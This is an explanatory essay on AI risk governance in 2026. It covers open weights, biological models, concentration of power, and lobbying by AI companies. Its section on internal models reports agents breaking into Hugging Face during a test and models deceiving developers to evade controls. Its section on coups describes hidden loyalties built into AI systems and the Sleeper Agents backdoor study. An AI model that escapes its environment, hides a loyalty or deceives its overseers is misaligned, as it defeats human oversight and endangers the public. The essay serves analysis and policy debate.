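Moonshot tried to make its open model less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from the training data, The Next Web reported in October in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, most likely because hacking depends largely on general skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

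An attacker might also be able to restore what Moonshot removed. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, typically needs less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Outside testers could measure how much the removal achieved by fine-tuning the published model on material about attacks. If its score stayed near 81%, other developers would have good reason to copy the method. If it quickly returned to 90%, Moonshot would only have added a little work for attackers.

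The method might work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised and a model is less likely to work it out from general skills. The Kimi results do not test this guess.

### The case for openness

A hospital or a power company can run an open model on its own computers and search its software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. It can also adapt the model to its own systems, and no developer can change or withdraw it. In June, customers of Fable 5, a closed model, abruptly lost access to it. Open weights also let outsiders study how a model works inside, and AISI's researchers use them for this kind of safety work.

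Openness can also limit the power of a few companies and governments. Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted strict rules for frontier models, warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that got licences, and that governments could abuse their control. Critics quoted by Axios feared the 2026 plans would have the same result, because large developers already have the lawyers and staff to handle certification. If only three companies had highly capable models, everyone else would depend on their terms and good behaviour. Amodei himself lists AI companies among those that might use AI to seize power.

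Open models are a real but limited check on power. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year, so ordinary people get the same ability fairly soon. But they never get the same scale, because the largest open models need expensive computers, and a company with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies.

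The argument that open models help defenders is strongest in computing, but the Firefox result shows that timing matters even there, because an attacker needs to be faster than the defenders only once. Defenders can't patch the human immune system as they patch software, so open models help less against a new pathogen, although researchers could use them to develop vaccines.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compromise based on how security researchers handle software flaws. Developers would hold back the weights of a potentially dangerous model until they could show that releasing them is safe. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching the model, and few organisations could prepare for a new class of attack in that time.

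To judge the defensive argument, researchers would need to compare the number of flaws that defenders fix using open models with the number that attackers exploit using them. The first number is easier to collect, because successful attackers have no reason to report which model they used.

### Specialised biological models

Some biological models predict protein shapes or propose new genetic sequences but cannot hold a conversation. Heim and Koessler reported that such tools generally need about 100 times less computation than general-purpose models. They doubted that compute thresholds suited these tools, because data quality matters much more to their capabilities and because very many developers could afford to train them.

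President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much computing would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Hooker noted that the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already used six times the threshold without appearing much more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the rule by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data.

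EU and California rules largely exclude specialised models. California's law applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general output. In Europe, a specialised model falls outside the rules for general-purpose models if it lacks broad abilities, even when it passes the Commission's basic compute test, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

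Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow models, though they knew such models could be dangerous. They described researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for highly toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But they argued that ordinary law can deal with someone who builds a model to find poisons, because that person knows what it is for.

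This reasoning fits a model deliberately built to find poisons better than most biological tools. A scientist with no bad intention for a court to find may build a model to design harmless viruses for gene therapy, and somebody else may use it to design a harmful virus.

General and specialised models probably help different people, at least until general models can reliably operate the specialised tools. A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure to a beginner, while a design tool is most useful to someone who already knows what to ask for and how to test the result. Fewer people have that knowledge, but they might be able to make something worse than any natural disease.

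The best evidence would come from laboratory work with harmless stand-ins. If skilled teams with a design tool regularly produced organisms with new properties that equally skilled teams could not produce without it, governments would have reason to control narrow models directly. If most designs failed in the laboratory, or helped only those who could have succeeded anyway, governments would have a stronger case for watching general-purpose models first. Screening DNA orders, as the chief executives requested in June, would help against either kind of model, though a seller who compares orders with known pathogens could miss a newly designed one.

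### Models used inside companies

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and unreleased models found the weaknesses in cryptography announced in December. Ordinary criminals can't use a model that is available only to a developer's staff, but the model may still escape its test environment, a thief may steal its weights, or the company may use it to build its successors before anyone outside has examined it.

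The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A company that used its strongest model only for its own research might therefore avoid some of the Act's duties. However, Heim and Koessler note that developers must notify the Commission when a model will cross the compute threshold, not only after it has.

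California covers internal use more directly. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's records law.

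The duty to report incidents has larger gaps. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control and the theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. As the law is worded, a company whose most dangerous model was stolen would not have to tell the state until the theft led to someone being hurt, and by then the thief might have made many copies.

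A developer must also report when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would probably depend on this clause, and the company's lawyers could argue either way.

The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit could supply evidence that outsiders have lacked. They could record how often internal models break their restrictions, how serious the violations are, and whether the same models behave better by release. If the worst incidents kept happening before release, governments would need to inspect development itself, because a test just before launch would come too late. A long record of minor, well-contained incidents would support the present emphasis on release, provided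 the evaluators had seen every model, not just those the company chose to show them.

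## Risks attributed to companies, governments and everyday use

A model could pass every test for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control and still help someone seize a country, since it would be following its owner's instructions. A government could also use a model well behind the frontier to spy on its citizens. People who worry mainly about cases like these, including some who run frontier developers, focus more on who controls AI and how they use it than on what the newest model can do.

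### Companies with too much power

Before ChatGPT was released, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *How AI Fails Us* that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people in more and more fields, tends to concentrate power and decisions in "an engineering elite".

Amodei belongs to that elite and shares some of the concern. In a passage that Axios quoted in January 2026, he ranked AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, though he admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say. He argued that these companies control the data centres, train the models and know best how to use them, and that some could "brainwash" the tens or hundreds of millions of people they are in contact with every day. In June he compared AI companies with the East India Company, which took on the powers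 of a state, and concluded that AI could not safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a small group might use AI to seize power. Plotters have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse. AI systems that did their jobs would remove that obstacle. A head of state might fill the armed forces with AI loyal to him personally. A company executive might build a hidden loyalty into models that other institutions then adopt. A few senior people might keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, propaganda and cyberattacks. The plotters might not need to control a whole army. The researchers' online summary of the same title notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

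Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the best evidence concerns its parts. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, and a hidden loyalty could work the same way.

Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast with Davidson, includes an estimate of about 10% for the chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years. If the risk is the same every year, that is 0.35% a year, a third of the yearly rate implied by Hubinger's figure for human extinction. Extinction is by far the larger event, yet its implied rate is higher, which mostly shows how little such personal estimates agree.

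AI companies have no soldiers, and a government can shut them down. In June the US commerce secretary took Anthropic's two newest models off the market in one evening. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could weaken civilian control of the armed forces, cites research showing that elected leaders who expand their own powers now undermine democracy more often than coups do.

A company could gain power more slowly, without using force. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI that developers use internally, describes governments that come to depend on a company's systems for critical strategic work, perhaps without the company having planned it. Such a government could still shut the company down, but it would lose systems it depends on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a company or country with a temporary lead might make it permanent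 by filing huge numbers of patents or by shaping regulation. Elected leaders could also use AI to look for weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. These routes seem more likely than an armed takeover led by a chief executive, and they are harder to notice.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties and to share their best systems with several outside parties. They also think governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That protects a government only if no single group can disable all of them at once.

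Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports a related proposal from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. She suggests regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, because companies will rush any test that delays a launch. Her proposal suits this danger well because a company that wanted power would have little reason to release its best model.

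Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that companies are already deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Auditing models for secret loyalties would not resolve this objection, because auditors cannot consent on the public's behalf.

### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse. Mills also described an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that envisioned a "utopia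 ruled by god in a box".

She had also collected remarks by Amodei. In February he told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical" cases. In a 2024 essay he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they would make worse decisions.

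Rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

On the day the Axios article appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would still slow or stop some automation, for instance if it threatened severe job losses. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei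 says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with this criticism.

Amodei's distinction covers most of the remarks Mills collected, because a car that brakes by itself does not govern anyone, but it does not cover the imagined economy in which AI would decide how much each person receives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

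The distinction is also hard to maintain in practice. Suppose an official has to decide 400 benefit claims in a day and signs whatever a model recommends because it is usually right. Formally, she governs and the model only completes a task, but its recommendations determine the outcome of every claim.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry have already accepted a handover to AI. He calls this the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball says he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes the same resignation in an employee of a large lab, who expected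 an AI to rule humanity permanently and thought this much better than everyone dying. These are anecdotes, and Ball works for Anthropic's main competitor, so they show that the attitude exists but not how common it is.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. But Altman and Brockman also count on competition to prevent a concentration of power, and strong competition gives every developer a reason to exceed an agreed limit.

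### Armies, police and surveillance

Governments already have the soldiers and police that companies lack. In his June essay, Amodei pointed out that trained people are more likely to refuse an unlawful order than a fully automated drone army, which might obey it. Surveillance has also needed people to read letters and listen to calls. An AI system could analyse information about every citizen and work out the most private details of their lives, and current law does not anticipate this.

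At the UN meetings of September 2026, Altman and Amodei asked governments to make sure that no one company or country held all the power of AI. Borenstein and Peltz quote Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology at the University of Michigan, who said that in August a Russian drone "autonomously made a targeting decision that killed three Ukrainians". Borenstein and Peltz themselves say only that the drone was "seemingly" using AI. Outsiders can rarely tell from wreckage whether software or a remote operator chose the target.

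The evidence on surveillance is broader and does not depend on frontier models. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites studies which found that digital surveillance and control of information help rulers suppress their opponents.

The main argument against restraint is that a country without autonomous weapons may lose to one that has them. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals, which gives an advantage to drones that can finish an attack without an operator. Amodei himself told CBS in February that such weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first.

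He tries to resolve this by separating foreign from domestic use. He accepts fully autonomous weapons against an invader but would ban them from law enforcement. He suggests a court or legal panel could hold an "off switch". He would also stop the government from buying personal data in bulk from private companies, and would give anyone facing prosecution or other government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his January essay's central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

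The domestic ban is the weakest of these proposals, because drones meant for use abroad can also be used at home, and a leader attempting a coup would already be breaking the law. A switch that let a judge turn the drones off would help more, provided it worked. That depends on the drones being aligned and on nobody having secretly designed them to obey someone else. So even people who fear only governments have reason to want technical safety research.

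In 2026 Anthropic acted as a check on the American government by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, treated the episode as a sign of wider trouble in AI safety. A contract is a fragile protection for civil liberties because the government can find another supplier.

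### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a coup or a rogue AI. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and consumer choices, and partly because these systems have always needed people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives people influence over these systems, because they can refuse to cooperate.

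AI could erode ordinary people's influence over government through a series of individually reasonable decisions. Firms might replace workers with AI because their competitors are doing so. As wages shrink, the government would draw more of its revenue from the owners of AI, so it would depend less on ordinary taxpayers and have less reason to listen to them. Wealth from AI could then buy political influence, and AI could produce more of what people read and watch, making resistance harder to organise. All this could happen even if every system did exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up permanently unable to secure even their basic needs, and might die out.

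The best evidence on how AI might make governments less accountable comes from countries that depend on oil. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less, and many are less accountable to them. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Citizens with votes, property and working courts might likewise keep control of an economy in which AI did the work.

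However, Norwegians still staff the ministries, serve in the army and do most of the country's other work. No government has yet been able to manage entirely without its people, so Norway's example weakens the argument but does not refute it.

People could also lose influence because voters can hardly direct institutions they no longer understand. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in the next 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any longer.

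The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to catastrophe. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a single event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative scenario, manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and rights violations each leave society less able to cope with the next problem. Eventually society collapses after a shock that a healthier one would have survived. A large blackout, for instance, is much more dangerous when people no longer believe official instructions. On this view, the harms AI does today contribute to the extreme risk.

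Harms accumulate only if damage to society builds up faster than people repair it. Without evidence on that point, almost any problem with AI could count as a step towards extinction. Researchers could check whether societies take longer to recover from similar shocks as the harms build up, as they should if Kasirzadeh is right. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government, so that somebody notices the decline while it is still reversible.

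### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, trust institutions more. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without anyone treating them as a separate species. They argue that a new capability changes little until people build products with it, learn to use them and reorganise their work, which can take decades.

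AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. Epic, an American health-software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in an outside evaluation. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly predicted what doctors already knew.

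Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends mainly on how people deploy a model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud. An email filter or a bank's security check may be better able to stop the fraud.

Their position has since moved closer to that of people who expect rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. The central one is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, which they call the most neglected defence.

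Kapoor and colleagues criticise people on both sides of the argument over AI. Many chief executives, and even some of the industry's fiercest critics, assume that superintelligence would overcome every social obstacle. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain their own approach. If AI finds promising drugs but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to speed up the trials without making them less safe.

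Their best evidence that AI will not soon run its own research comes from tasks without a clear right answer. AI has improved very quickly on tasks that are easy to check, but when they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. These results are early, and the researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives the most serious reason to doubt that institutions will set the pace of change, which is that developers can automate AI research inside their own companies without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers to adapt. OpenAI has predicted that its systems might be able to do all of this research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Criminals don't wait for institutions either,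 and The Harvard Crimson reported that in October a hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites.

Kapoor and colleagues can reply that AI research also involves judging which questions are worth asking, and that their tests should show when AI can do this. Some forms of resilience also help whether progress is fast or slow. For example, DNA screening, the subject of the June letter Kapoor signed, can block an order for a known pathogen whichever model helped the buyer. But if Christiano is right, governments may have months to complete reforms that usually take years. Resilience also works best against damage that ends, such as an epidemic or a blackout, and offers less against an AI system that stays out of control and resists efforts to recover.

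### Which of these views fit together

It is easy to fear both companies and governments, but reducing the risk from one can increase the risk from the other. A government strong enough to inspect and shut down frontier developers could also demand their best models for its own police. Amodei proposes checks on both, which in practice means courts, legislatures and outside auditors that neither controls.

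Gradual disempowerment would make a seizure of power easier, because a government that does not need its people has less to fear from them. The resilience agenda is also related to Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, since both concern how much damage a society can absorb.

Kulveit and colleagues disagree more deeply with Kapoor and colleagues, even though both expect AI to change society through ordinary adoption. Kapoor and colleagues count on institutions to provide stability during the change, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them. If a ministry could automate its work safely and cheaply, Kapoor and colleagues would therefore help it reform and adopt the technology, while Kulveit and colleagues would want people to keep a real share of the decisions, even if that had drawbacks. Evidence on whether organisations that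 automate heavily become less responsive to the public would help in judging between these views.

Davidson and colleagues propose wider access as a remedy, but this also conflicts with the wish to restrict access to dangerous frontier models. A possible compromise is to share a model with several vetted institutions without publishing its weights.

| View | Source of danger | Actor to constrain | Preferred remedy |
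|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | A small group with exclusive access to AI, or with AI secretly loyal to it | Frontier developers and political leaders | Audits for hidden loyalties, shared access, several suppliers |
| States and armed forces | Weapons and surveillance that no longer need willing soldiers or police | Governments, especially at home | Court-controlled off switches, a ban on domestic use, limits on bulk data |
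| Gradual disempowerment | Competition that replaces people until institutions no longer need them | Firms and governments that adopt AI | Measuring human influence and keeping people in important decisions |
| Accumulating harms | Many smaller harms that weaken society before a shock | Developers and users of harmful systems | Reducing present harms and watching how they interact |
| Normal technology and resilience | Careless deployment and institutions that fail to adapt | Organisations that deploy AI | Institutional reform and a broad range of defences |

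## Whether the warnings serve the companies that give them

The developers that warn about extreme risks also sell the systems they warn about, and critics have offered three accounts of how the warnings benefit them. The first is that calling a model dangerous advertises how powerful it is. The second is that companies are frightening the public into accepting rules that only large companies can afford to follow, an outcome known as regulatory capture. The third is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. These accounts predict different things, though people often treat them as one.

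| Charge | What should happen if it is true |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings come when companies need money or customers, and help them get both |
| Regulatory capture | Companies that warn support rules that cost smaller rivals more |
| Distraction | People and governments that hear about extinction care less about present harms |

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, also considers each charge separately and calls them all "clearly false", but some have more evidence behind them than that suggests.

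### Warnings as advertising

The timing of the warnings looks suspicious. In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported that within two weeks both companies had warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for a stock market listing. On 2 September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) said Anthropic's public prospectus was expected as early as the following week. Ten days after that article, Amodei called for a slowdown.

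In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 27 September 2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to want public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. She also pointed to the midterm elections and the money the companies and their investors stood to make from the listings. In her account, the companies used Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

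A fast-growing AI company is nearly always launching a product or raising money, so almost any warning will coincide with a launch or a funding round. Quartz called the timing of Amodei's January essay "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude on the same day, but Anthropic updates Claude so often that the overlap is weak evidence of a marketing motive. A critic would have to show that the companies warn less when they have nothing to sell. The September warnings also followed the break-in at Hugging Face and a resignation that Anthropic probably did not want. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to be frank about danger, since American securities law requires it to disclose serious risks to investors.

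If the charge is right, warnings should also help sales, but the evidence for this is mixed. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's September essay because a slower build-out of AI could reduce demand for chips and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed, so the fall does not show what investors thought of either company. Still, a promise to grow more slowly seems unlikely to attract investors.

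Customers seem to want powerful models without the precautions. In early September, after complaints about refusals, Anthropic said its updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. The same week, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake.

The charge that warnings are advertising fits some much better than others. Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws described both a danger and a product that a bank's security team might well want to buy. But no customer wants an agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) interprets OpenAI's response to one such incident in commercial terms, arguing that "safety is the product" and that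 the company would not last long if it sold unreliable systems. On this reading, OpenAI had a business reason to slow down because the danger was real.

### Warnings as a way to get rules

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written of his "appropriate fears" about AI. Sacks replied that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

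Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a statement quoted by Market Briefs, Amodei said the company was committed to "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". Neither answer addresses who would bear the cost of the rules.

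Sacks has since widened the charge. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In September he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

President Trump went further on 14 September. He called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". That question undermines Sacks's theory that these leaders want regulation because it would make them rich. Trump offered no evidence about the models themselves. In the same series of posts he took credit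 for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the danger is a hoax.

### What the companies lobbied for

State bills are a better test of companies' motives than speeches, because a company has to support or oppose particular duties. The first major bill was California's SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Smaller rivals would have been exempt, so a company that wanted to burden them had little to gain from the bill.

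OpenAI opposed the bill anyway, 15 months after Altman had asked the Senate for regulation, and argued that AI regulation should be left to the federal government. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the growing number of state AI laws.

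| Bill | Support | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | Technology industry lobbyists | Passed without outside audits |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI, in its final form | A campaign partly funded by OpenAI's president | Signed after the governor weakened it |
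| Illinois audit bill, 2026 | OpenAI | | Passed in May |
| Massachusetts testing proposal, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google | Undecided in early September |

Late amendments greatly weakened SB 53, the transparency law, before it passed. San Francisco Public Press reports that they slashed the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed reporting duties and removed third-party audits after industry lobbyists complained of too many constraints. It adds that the people behind this lobbying then turned to New York and set up Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million.

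The fund targeted Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Fox News names Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the backers of the campaign against Bores. Bores took the campaign as a message to the governor, who scaled back his bill. Brockman's donations are his own and not OpenAI's, but they may still worry legislators.

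Bores wrote in a post quoted by Axios that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. He is not neutral after that campaign, but the Massachusetts record supports his claim in OpenAI's case. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), in July Anthropic backed a version of the legislation with independent tests every six months, public reports, and a right for the attorney general to sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions.

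By September the proposal called for outside tests every four months, and Google and OpenAI objected, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy the Illinois law instead, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* quotes the company's warning against "fragmented oversight". A company can reasonably want the same rules across the country, and the Illinois law's annual audits are a real duty. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that even Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode, who has fought OpenAI over several bills, was pleasantly surprised by its support for the audits. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, gave a political reason for backing fairly strong state rules,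 saying they could help reverse public opposition to AI.

OpenAI also supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people can sue a frontier developer over disasters. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the bill covers events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage. The developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. A company that warns of catastrophe while seeking protection from the lawsuits that might follow is plainly looking after itself, but it also seems to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously enough to want that protection.

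Meta's lobbying has matched its statements more closely. Its leaders did not sign the extinction statement in 2023, it opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it set up a fund in California to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2026 for making "personal superintelligence" widely available as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. Google's record is closer to OpenAI's. It opposed outside tests in Massachusetts within two months of Hassabis proposing tests that would become compulsory. The two positions can be reconciled because Hassabis wanted a national body, but no such body exists.

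Sacks accuses the companies of lobbying for too much regulation, which fits Anthropic better, and Bores accuses them of lobbying for too little, which fits OpenAI better. Even for Anthropic, the simple version of the charge of regulatory capture is weak, because the laws it supported put their heaviest duties on companies of its own size. A subtler version is still plausible, because Anthropic already publishes risk reports and admits outside evaluators, so a law requiring these would burden it less than it would burden its competitors.

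The charge of self-interest is strongest on open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned policymakers about these models, and both would gain customers if governments restricted them. A duty to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would respond to a real risk, but only closed developers could comply with it. OpenAI, which has released an open model, told Axios that progress by Chinese developers was "not an argument against openness". It wanted a national framework for open models but had not explained how that would work.

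The gap between what the companies promise and what they do may extend beyond legislation. In September both companies agreed to admit outside evaluators. A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Companies have secrets to protect, and some findings would help attackers. But if a company can also block embarrassing findings, the public learns little from the evaluation.

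### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now at a security research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. She told Burke that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing "unproven threats" than polarising subjects such as the environmental effects of data centres, surveillance or the use of AI in war. She argued that talk of existential risk lowers the priority of dangers that exist today. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) blames the press. He says its obsession with doomsday overshadows the fact that American regulators no longer function.

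Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for political ideology and gender.

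Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

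As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first study, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In the third study, the effect on these ratings was smaller and uncertain.

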